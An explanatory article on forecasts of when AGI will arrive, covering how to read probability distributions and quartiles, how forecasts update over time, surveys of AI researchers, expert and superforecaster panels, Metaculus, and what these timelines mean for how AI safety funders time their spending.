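# When AGI will arrive: what experts and forecasters expect, and how their timelines change AI safety funding

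## Reading a forecast of when AGI arrives

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats humans across most work. The term is older than today's AI industry. *AGI*, a note on definitions by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, quotes a 1997 definition of systems usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations", which was written with international security in mind. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and several companies say they intend to build it. Researchers, forecasters and company leaders disagree about when AGI will arrive, with forecasts ranging from the next year or two into the next century. The disagreement matters to the foundations and donors who fund AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing great harm. A funder who expects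 AGI in five years has reason to spend faster than one who expects it in forty.

### From a single date to a curve

People in the field call a forecast of when AGI will arrive a "timeline", and in conversation they usually give it as one number. That number summarizes an arrival distribution, which spreads probability over the years in which AGI might arrive. The distribution is most useful when drawn as a cumulative curve, whose height at any year is the probability that AGI has arrived by the end of that year. The curve starts near zero and levels off at 100 percent, or lower if the forecaster thinks AGI may never arrive.

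The median is the year when the curve reaches 50 percent on the vertical axis. The lower and upper quartiles are the years when it reaches 25 and 75 percent. Half the probability lies between those two years, so a wide gap means the forecaster is very unsure of the date.

Few people can give a probability for every future year, so *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, then fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to the three points. This is a sensible shortcut, but beyond the last point, the probability assigned to very late dates comes from the shape of the fitted curve, not from the respondent.

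Those late dates are why a forecast's summary numbers, such as the mode and the median, can differ. AGI can't arrive in the past, so the early side of a distribution covers only a few years, while the late side can stretch for decades. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for short timelines and publishes his full distribution. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord examines Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year (the mode) is 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is only 27 percent. The median is 2030. The forecast gives a 10 percent chance of arrival by 2027, and the chance doesn't reach 90 percent until some time after 2050.

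The mean is an even worse summary, because a small chance of a very late date can change it a lot. Moving a tenth of the probability from 2050 to 2150 raises the mean by ten years but leaves a median of 2030 unchanged. The 2026 note *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* explains that the mean is infinite or undefined if there is any chance that AGI never arrives. Averaging only over the cases where AGI does arrive avoids this problem, but the median needs no such adjustment as long as "never" has less than half the probability.

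Readers can easily miss such conditions in published figures. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the experts' quartile years as 2039, 2050 and 2065, but these years assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert thought that 80 percent likely, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5) rather than 50 percent.

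Journalists have also mixed up the mode and the median. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that several newspapers compared the group's old modal year, 2027, with its new medians, which made the shift to later dates look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. Ord suspects that much of the public disagreement has a similar source. The same probability distribution can support both "It could happen within a few years" and "it will more likely take ten or twenty", even though they sound like rival forecasts.

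### Two invented distributions

The two distributions here are made up to keep the arithmetic simple. Both count years from the start of 2027 and give AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving at the end of each of four years. Those are years 2, 5, 10 and 20 in the aggressive distribution, and years 10, 25, 40 and 80 in the conservative one. "Aggressive" and "conservative" mean only that these years are early or late.

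| Cumulative probability | Aggressive | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | end of year 2 (2028) | end of year 10 (2036) |
| 50 percent (median) | end of year 5 (2031) | end of year 25 (2051) |
| 75 percent | end of year 10 (2036) | end of year 40 (2066) |
| 100 percent | end of year 20 (2046) | end of year 80 (2106) |

Their cumulative curves rise in steps, and each quartile year is the first date at which the curve reaches 25%, 50% or 75%. The means are 9.25 and 38.75 years, well above the medians of 5 and 25, again because of the late dates. Neither distribution has a mode, since all four dates are equally likely. Neither gives any probability to AGI never arriving, which a real forecast should.

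### What a year without AGI does to the curve

Suppose a year ends and AGI has not come. The probability that sat on that year has to go somewhere, and the rule is to share it among the remaining dates in proportion to what they already had. If F(t) is the height of the cumulative curve at year t, then the chance of arrival by year t, given no arrival by an earlier year s, is

(F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)).

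If 2028 ends without AGI, the aggressive distribution gives years 5, 10 and 20 a third each, and those become its quartile years. The median moves from the end of 2031 to the end of 2036, a shift of five years after two years of waiting, even though the chance of arrival at the end of 2031 rises from 25 to 33 percent. A forecaster whose median keeps moving later is therefore not necessarily confused, though a long run of such moves is some evidence that the forecast put too much probability on the early years. The conservative distribution doesn't change until the end of 2036, because it put no probability on earlier dates.

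In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson worked out how fast confidence in AGI's arrival should fall as years pass without it, using almost no information about AI itself. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the method clearly. Each year is treated as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. The simplest version, Laplace's rule of succession, starts from one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so after N failed years the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + 2). Counting from 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field, to 2021 gives 65 failures and a chance of 1/67, about 1.5 percent.

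Laplace's rule starts absurdly high, since it would have put the chance of AGI in the Dartmouth researchers' first year at 50 percent. Davidson therefore bases the starting chance on how long other ambitious technologies took, and adds a number of "virtual successes" that sets how firmly to hold it. With a starting yearly chance f and v virtual successes, the yearly chance after n years of failure is 1/(1/f + n/v). If the starting chance is 1/100 and there is one virtual success, a century of failure halves the yearly chance to 1/200. With ten virtual successes, the same century lowers it only to 1/110.

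When the yearly chance of success is uncertain, the median remaining wait grows as years pass without success, because a long wait is evidence that the problem is hard. If everyone knew that the yearly chance was exactly 1/100, the median wait would be 69 years however long people had already waited. When the chance is uncertain and v is 1, the median wait starts at 99 years and grows to 199 after a century of failure.

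Davidson counted trials by calendar year, by each 1 percent rise in the computing power behind the largest AI system, and by each 1 percent rise in total research effort, and gave the three versions equal weight. The central estimate was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036. All three versions leave out how close existing AI systems are to AGI, which most forecasters try to judge. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt lowered the odds of very early arrival because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress that Greenblatt had thought plausible. Some forerunners of AGI had been due that year, though not AGI itself. Greenblatt also saw a reasonable case that the year's steady trend should raise the chance of full automation by 2033, but not by enough to outweigh the evidence against early dates.

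Readers can sometimes separate the effect of passing time on a forecast from the effect of new information. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a long-running question on the public forecasting platform Metaculus, had quartile dates of October 2026, April 2030 and April 2038 in an older snapshot. In a 2026 snapshot, they were March 2028, November 2030 and October 2036. Time passing without AGI can only push quartile dates later. The 75 percent date moved a year and a half earlier, so the forecasters must have learned something, or different people must have joined the forecast.

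### Different events under one name

Readers need to know what each forecast means by AGI before they can compare these dates. Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines could do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers, and told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a commercially available system with a narrower range of abilities. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

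Ajeya Cotra, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposes a much more demanding event, "self-sufficient AI". This is a population of AI systems, along with the chip factories, power plants and robots they need, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs must be able to run this machinery, and someone must already have put them in charge of it.

| Source | Work covered | Must anyone have deployed it? | Cost limit |
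|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | every task | no | cheaper than humans |
| Davidson | virtually any cognitive task | no | no more than a human |
| Forecasting Research Institute | non-physical work | it must be on the market | five times human labour |
| Cotra | physical and cognitive | yes, throughout the AI supply chain | none |

The definition of AGI can move a forecast by years or decades. Metaculus runs a second question on "weakly general" AI, and its median in the 2026 snapshot was September 2027, three years before the median for general AI. Grace and colleagues found that forecasts differed by about 70 years depending on whether they asked about all tasks or all occupations, and nobody has fully explained the gap. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that Metaculus's definition of general AI is too strict because it requires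 robotics, and too lax because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

The definition of AGI matters more for people who expect it soon. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra estimates that when a timeline is only a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median. For example, automating AI research might mean that AIs could make any progress at all without humans, that losing the AIs would slow research more than losing the humans, or that humans only slow it down. Cotra's guesses for when each of these will happen span roughly five years. Some commentators, using looser definitions, think AGI is already here.

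Forecasters can disagree even when the question is precisely worded. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee, debating Cotra in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, believes it might never happen. They disagree about robots and factories, not about what the term means.

Another condition to check is the assumed pace of development. Since mid-2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast when AGI would arrive if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, as its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) makes explicit. Anyone who thinks governments might slow development would need to shift those dates later before planning around them.

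### Why a funder needs the whole curve

Whether a funder does more good by spending money now or by investing it to spend later depends on when AGI arrives. Money spent now can train researchers and start organisations whose work builds on itself. Invested at 5 percent a year above inflation, $100 million grows to about $110 million in two years and about $339 million in 25, and waiting lets the funder choose projects when people know more. If AGI arrives in two years, a funder who invested has gained little and may have missed the chance to influence how it was built. If it arrives in 25, a funder who spent early has given up more than two thirds of what the fund could have bought.

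A median is not enough to decide this. A project that takes six years to produce results, and is worthless if AGI comes first, keeps half its expected value on the aggressive distribution, which gives a 50 percent chance that AGI has arrived by then. On the conservative distribution it keeps all its value. If a forecaster were certain that AGI would come at the end of year 5, the median would be the same as on the aggressive distribution, but the project would be worth nothing. Ord makes this calculation for writing a book, which needs about five years to have an effect. With a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) within five years, the book keeps 80 percent of its expected value, a smaller loss than Ord had once assumed.

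Planning by a single date also goes wrong when the date moves. In February 2024, Kokotajlo gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by about 2027, and so expected "to need the money sometime in the next 3 years". Two years later, Kokotajlo had moved the 50 percent date to the end of 2030. A fund that planned to spend everything by the earlier date would have run out of money almost four years before the new one.

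The word "conservative" can mislead here, because a late forecast of AGI is cautious about technological progress but doesn't err on the side of safety. A funder who plans on the conservative distribution assumes there is no chance of AGI before the end of 2036, by which time the aggressive distribution gives a 75 percent chance. If the aggressive distribution is right, AGI will probably arrive before that funder has spent the money or started the work. Being unsure which distribution is right doesn't make it safe to plan on the later one, since someone who finds the two equally believable should still put a 25 percent chance on AGI by the end of 2031. 80,000 Hours compares dismissing the early forecasts for lack of a consensus to boarding an aeroplane that 30 percent of experts expect to explode.

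Relying on an early forecast can also be risky. If AGI comes in 2066, a fund that spent all its money by 2031 will have had nothing to give for 35 years. Ord recommends hedging, which means putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify. Ord thinks governments and universities do too little of this, while people who already work on AI safety may be going beyond hedging and betting on an early date.

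## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers about AGI go back to at least 2009. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the most useful for tracking their views over time, because the research group AI Impacts asked researchers almost the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

### Who answered

In each wave, AI Impacts wrote to people who had recently published at leading AI venues. In 2022 it invited a random half of those who had published the previous year at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Grace and colleagues report that 738 people took part, 17 percent of those contacted. In 2023 the team added four more venues and found email addresses for 20,066 authors. Of those with a working address, 15 percent responded, or 2,778 people. The 2016 response rate was "somewhat higher", according to *FAQ* (Grace, 2025), in which the survey's lead researcher defends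 its methods.

Five in six people did not answer, and those who did may have had unusual opinions. The team offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and described its subject only as the future of AI progress. It also looked up public details of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Highly cited authors and researchers in Asia were also less likely to respond. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the rest, so a fuller sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

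*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the opposite concern, that such surveys attract researchers optimistic about the field's potential. But only 7.6 percent of the 2023 respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level AI would arrive, so enthusiasts for the subject can't have dominated the results.

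### The questions and the dates

The team randomly assigned respondents to one of two questions about human-level AI. The tasks question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupations question was about "full automation of labor", the point at which, for every occupation, "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". For both questions, the team told respondents to consider only feasibility and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

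| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task: 10 percent chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task: 50 percent chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Answers to the tasks question | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Every occupation: 10 percent chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation: 50 percent chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Answers to the occupations question | 97 | 202 | 774 |

These dates come from averaging the respondents' fitted curves. Grace and colleagues show the 25 and 75 percent years only in a chart. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 data and prints the nearest figures, the 20 and 80 percent years. For tasks, these are 2031 and 2110. Interpolating between the printed points puts the 25 percent year at about 2033 and the 75 percent year between 2060 and 2100.

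For occupations, the 20 and 80 percent years are 2051 and 2843. The 25 percent year is therefore about 2060, but the 75 percent year could be almost anywhere from the 2150s to the 2700s. This is partly because some respondents answered "never", which the team recorded as 100 million years, so those answers add nothing to the averaged curve at any relevant date.

Between 2022 and 2023, the median for tasks moved 13 years earlier, after moving by only one year in the previous six. The median for occupations moved 48 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The change in venues doesn't explain the shift, because in 2023 the medians for tasks were only about three months apart between respondents from the two original conferences and those from the four new venues.

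Forecasts for nearer milestones changed much less. Both waves asked about 32 specific abilities, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. On average, the forecast dates moved one year earlier, though 11 of the 32 moved later. Researchers seem to have changed their minds mainly about the distant goal, although a date ten years away has less room to move than one forty years away.

### Why tasks and occupations got different dates

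The 2023 survey forecast high-level machine intelligence by 2047 but full automation of occupations only by 2116, 69 years later. The gap was 77 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job too. Full automation of occupations should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't mean that any respondent gave contradictory answers.

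Grace and colleagues point to differences between the questions that may have contributed to the gap. Only people answering the tasks question were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so those answering the occupations question could allow for wars and other disasters. This can't easily explain the whole gap. Around 2050, the curve for tasks is a little above 50 percent and the curve for occupations is at about 20 percent. For disasters alone to explain the difference, respondents would have to expect one to derail AI in more than half of the cases where it would otherwise have arrived by then.

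The occupations question also came after respondents had given dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an existing job they thought would be among the last to be automated. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences and healthcare. Someone who has just thought of a very hard case will probably give a later date for "all occupations", and the tasks question included no such prompt.

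That can't be the full explanation either, because the dates for surgeons and for AI researchers were also later than the date for every task. Thinking about the last job to be automated shouldn't affect a forecast about surgeons. More likely, people see an occupation as more than a bundle of tasks. A surgeon also takes responsibility for patients and has to win their trust, and respondents may have counted this despite the instruction to think only about feasibility. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that participants may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. An experiment that put the same series of questions before the tasks question would show how much the order matters.

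Another part of the survey gives the earlier date some support. Researchers estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. Projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 more years to reach human level, much closer to the 24 years from the tasks question than to the 93 years from the occupations question. But the projection assumes a constant pace, and nobody knows how many areas must reach human level before AI can do everything.

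People who cite the survey usually give only the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both dates. Adamczewski prefers to merge the two sets of answers, which (with a different way of averaging) gives a median of 2073. Merging stops readers from picking the date they like, but 2073 deserves no more confidence than either original date, because it is a compromise between two very different answers to what should be nearly the same question.

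The survey is better evidence of how opinion has changed than of when AGI will come. Its wording stayed almost the same from wave to wave, so whatever distorts the answers probably distorts each wave in a similar way. Both medians moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. A funder who plans around 2047 should know that researchers from the same pool gave a median of 2116 when asked about jobs.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

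The team also asked for forecasts in two ways. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of human-level AI would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20 and 50 years for questions about occupations. Someone with a settled view of how likely arrival is by each date would give consistent answers either way, since both sets of answers are points on the same probability curve.

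For the tasks question in 2023, the median forecast was 17 years away (about 2040) among people who gave years and 34 years away (about 2057) among people who gave probabilities. The published median of 2047 combines the two groups. The individual answers that Adamczewski tabulates show the same effect. The median answer was 20 years when the question asked how long it would take to reach a 50 percent chance, but 30 percent when it asked for the chance within 20 years.

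Asking for probabilities gave later dates in all three waves, but *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found no significant difference between the two forms of question in a 2024 survey that asked AI researchers and members of the public when AI might have experiences of its own.

Researchers disagreed widely even when they answered the same question in the same form. Some gave the number of years until they expected a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task, and the middle 70 percent of their answers ranged from 7 to 50 years. Few researchers seem to have realised how far apart they were. When the team asked a separate group how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about this date, only 10 percent said "a lot".

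### Researchers' views since 2023

Respondents answered the 2023 survey in October of that year, before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems or solve a famous open problem. AI has since advanced in mathematics much faster than they expected.

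The 2023 curve gave roughly a 10 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2027. If 2027 passes without such machines and nothing else is learned, the median should move from 2047 into the 2050s. But researchers have learned a great deal since 2023, and much of it points towards earlier dates, so nobody can work out from the 2023 answers what the same people would say today.

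A newer wave, which AI Impacts ran in 2024, could show this, but its results are overdue. Grace wrote in October 2025 that they were "coming soon", but the AI Impacts blog still listed none in May 2026. Any results published now would describe opinions from two years earlier.

Other recent surveys don't fill the gap. Grace describes a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues that was 53 percent larger than the 2023 survey but had a response rate of only 4 percent. Grace also objects that O'Donovan and colleagues didn't explain how they chose whom to invite and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed responses. Grace runs the rival survey, but a 4 percent response rate does leave much more room for bias than the 2023 survey's 15 percent.

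Sandle (November 2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35 percent of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39 percent said faster. The two questions differ too much to measure a change in opinion, and neither is about when AGI will arrive, but the answers matter for forecasts that assume development will continue at full speed.

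Employees of AI companies expect very fast progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91 percent of surveyed staff at the AI company Anthropic expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then. They see new models early, but they also chose to work at a company that expects AI to become very powerful, so we can't generalize from their answers to the whole field. The closest recent estimate for the field is the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050, which comes from a selected panel and uses a narrower definition of AGI.

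### Why knowing AI is not enough

AI researchers have experience that is useful for forecasting. They can tell a real advance from a good demonstration, and they have seen some problems solved quickly while others remained unsolved for years. In a 2023 survey, 60 percent said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, while only 17 percent said it had been faster in the first half.

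The arrival date of AGI also depends on how much money investors keep putting in, how many chips manufacturers can make and what governments allow, and a specialist in computer vision may know little about any of these. Forecasting is also a separate skill, and Grace and colleagues cite research in which experts predicted poorly even within their own subjects. People usually improve by seeing how earlier predictions turned out, but as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, nobody can have a track record on AGI because it hasn't happened yet.

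Respondents with more years in the field or more citations did not give significantly different dates for human-level AI, though the groups compared were small, with about 35 to 65 people each. Most respondents had not studied the question closely before the survey, and they answered it along with many others in about 15 minutes.

In a large survey, guesses that are too early and too late tend to cancel out if respondents' mistakes are independent. But a question's wording shifts many people's answers in the same direction, and adding respondents doesn't remove that error. The 2023 survey had almost four times as many participants as the one before, which made its averages more precise, but its two medians were still 69 years apart.

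## Panels of experts, superforecasters and AI safety specialists

Forecasting panels reach far fewer people than AI Impacts did, but their organisers choose whom to ask and can ask the same people again months later to see who has changed their mind. In 2026, two groups of invited people gave median dates for AGI that were 17 years apart. The median was 2050 among experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, assuming AGI arrives this century, and 2033 among attendees of a meeting about existential risk. On Metaculus, where anyone can enter a forecast, the latest median is 2030.

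### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began surveying its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in the summer of 2025, roughly once a month, in a project planned to last three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the aim as finding out what different groups believe about AI and why. The experts are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. About 60 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, answer the same questions, as do about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had been unusually engaged participants in earlier research, so the institute reweights their answers to match the US population. Reweighting can correct for differences in age or education, but probably not for a greater willingness to answer surveys.

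The panel answered the AGI question in its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The question defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance in every mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote in the institute's summary describes AGI differently, as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". That description requires better performance but allows more exceptions.

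The experts and superforecasters both thought AGI was 80 percent likely to arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts gave a 25 percent chance that it arrives by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, while the superforecasters' median year was 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary doesn't include the superforecasters' 25 and 75 percent years, or any AGI date for the public.

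The three years given for the experts appear to be the median answers to three separate questions. If so, they show how unsure a typical expert is, but not how much the experts disagree. Readers could not tell from such figures whether the panel was split between people who are sure of 2030 and people who are sure of 2070.

### A vote that decides whether AGI exists

The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen. Using a vote avoids the need for a test covering every non-physical occupation, which nobody can run. But 2050 is then a forecast of when experts will recognise AGI, which could be some time after it arrives. They could also agree too early if a system impresses them before anyone has tried it in most jobs.

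The panel's three-year project began in 2025 and will end long before 2039 unless someone extends it, so the panel may not be there to vote. Panellists therefore had to imagine how a similar group would judge a system that none of them has seen.

In an early wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and reported the answers as the probabilities of the three outcomes. Critics pointed out that these are different quantities. A forecaster who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 20 percent for "rapid" while thinking it had no chance of happening. The institute then revised both its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel. The AGI question avoids this mistake by asking for the probability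 of a majority, though panellists still have to predict other people's opinions.

Requiring AGI to be on the market can also delay the date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in the panel's ninth wave, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some forecasters who expected early restrictions cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. A company could therefore have AGI for months or years without meeting the panel's definition. For a funder trying to influence how AGI is built, the date when a company first has it may matter more than the date when customers can buy it. The ninth wave covered risks and gave no new AGI date, and the institute said the next wave would cover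 benefits.

### Superforecasters have moved closer to the experts

In 2022, superforecasters expected AGI much later than experts did. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), an earlier Forecasting Research Institute project, asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 20.5 percent chance by 2050, and experts gave it 45.5 percent, although at most 15 experts answered. On another XPT question, superforecasters gave a 50 percent chance that an AI system would pass a set list of tests by 2060, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

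By 2026 the superforecasters' median was three years earlier than the experts'. The definitions and many of the participants had changed, and three years is small compared with the 26 years between the experts' lower and upper quartiles. But superforecasters also moved in the same direction on another LEAP question. In the first and eighth waves, the institute asked how much AI would matter by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

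Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average forecast rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Some participants changed their forecasts by more than these averages suggest, with 15 percent raising them by more than one level and 11 percent lowering them by more than one level.

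Superforecasters may have moved further because they had larger errors to correct. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they and the public had underestimated recent progress the most. Superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do on at least one nearer milestone too. The institute asked when an AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

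The experts' answers about impact also suggest that the panel's AGI definition is demanding. On average, they gave a 35 percent chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, but their median answers imply only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). Comparing an average with medians is rough, but many experts seem to think AI could matter as much as agriculture before a majority of the panel agrees that it is AGI.

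### The Summit on Existential Security

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, runs the Summit on Existential Security for people who lead work on existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control of its future. The organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026, before that year's summit, and 59 agreed to have their answers published.

The organisers defined AGI as AI that can "fully automate the vast majority (>90%) of roles in the 2025 economy". The definition includes physical jobs and requires machines to do each job better and more cheaply than people. The organisers asked respondents to consider only whether this was feasible, as in the AI Impacts survey. Every respondent gave the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance of AGI, and 48 also answered an optional question about a 25 percent chance.

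| | 25 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 48 | 59 |
| Median answer | 2030 | 2033 |
| Middle half of answers | 2028 to 2031 | 2031 to 2036 |
| Earliest and latest answers | 2026 and 2040 | 2027 and 2045 |

The latest of the 59 medians, 2045, is earlier than the LEAP experts' 2050. Some respondents said including physical jobs made their dates later, and one put the difference at one to three years. The gap between the two groups would therefore probably have been wider if the Summit's question had covered only office work, as LEAP's roughly did.

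A funder deciding how much to hold back for late arrival needs estimates for the later years, but the organisers did not ask for a 75 percent year, and the two medians don't determine it. A 25 percent chance by 2030 implies a yearly chance of about 7 percent from early 2026. Reaching 50 percent by 2033 then takes about 13 percent a year, so the typical respondent seems to expect the yearly chance to rise. If it stayed at 13 percent, the 75 percent year would be about 2038. If it fell back to 7 percent, perhaps because the growth in spending on AI had slowed, the 75 percent year would be about 2043.

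The attendees' medians were close together, but individual attendees may still have been uncertain. One person's distribution can be far wider than the spread of medians, as Kokotajlo's is.

The Summit's median is 83 years earlier than the 2116 that AI researchers gave in 2023 for full automation of every occupation. Readers of the published results disagreed about how to explain such differences. One pointed to the wording, since "more than 90 percent" of roles leaves out the hardest jobs. Another thought the choice of respondents explained most of it. Both probably matter, but the wording can't easily explain why the Summit's date is also 14 years earlier than the researchers' date for machines doing every task. Putting the Summit's question to a sample of AI researchers would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of respondents.

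### Were the attendees chosen for their views?

Some readers objected to the results being presented as the views of AI safety leaders. One critic said the organisers had picked people who already shared a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent holders of those ideas, and then polled them. This critic guessed that the people invited represent about 30 percent of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. The complaint was mainly about the survey's questions on where resources should go, but it also applies to the dates.

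A second critic named five camps that the usual circle leaves out and asked whether each camp's strongest opponents of the majority view had been invited. The five included the campaign group Pause AI, academic machine-learning researchers and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that building superintelligence would probably be fatal. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

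The organisers replied that a meeting about existential risk naturally selects for people who worry about it. They had recommended some memos at first, but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and some of their own choices did poorly. They also thought many people had answered the survey before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though their data on this was incomplete.

The reply deals fairly well with the memos, since a reading list is unlikely to have moved the AGI dates of people who run AI safety organisations by years. It answers the complaint about invitations less well. Another reader pointed out that someone who thinks AGI is very far away has less reason to work on AI safety at all, and no invitation list could fix the effect of this on timelines. People who worry about the harms of present-day AI often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend.

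In the survey, attendees who expected AGI earlier tended to give higher chances of extinction or permanent disempowerment, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Leaving out most unconcerned people would tend to make the correlation weaker than in the wider field, so a meeting that selects for concern probably also selects for early dates.

The 2033 median is good evidence of what this circle believes, but a funder whose staff and advisers come from the same circle shouldn't count it as independent support for its own early AGI dates.

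### Metaculus and its changing date

Metaculus tries to settle whether AGI exists with tests, where LEAP relies on a vote. A single AI system must be able to do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, using text, images and audio, in which the judges are actively trying to expose it as a machine
- control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions
- average at least 90 percent on a large set of exam questions covering many subjects
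- solve at least 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt

The system must be integrated enough to, for example, explain its exam answers or report on its progress with the car. One demonstration each is enough for the Turing test and the car. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, when its developers credibly state that it meets the criteria, or when a committee of the question's author and two AI experts decides that it does. An older version also required at least 75 percent in every exam subject. A saved copy of the page from March 2026, in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, lists only the 90 percent average, so forecasts made at different dates may not be for exactly the same event.

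Nobody can tell whether forecasters have these tests in mind or their own idea of AGI. Someone who reads only the question's headline may be predicting something much harder, since a system could pass the tests and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

| Date of snapshot | 25 percent | 50 percent | 75 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2030 | 2040 | 2072 |
| Early 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
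| Late October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| Second half of 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

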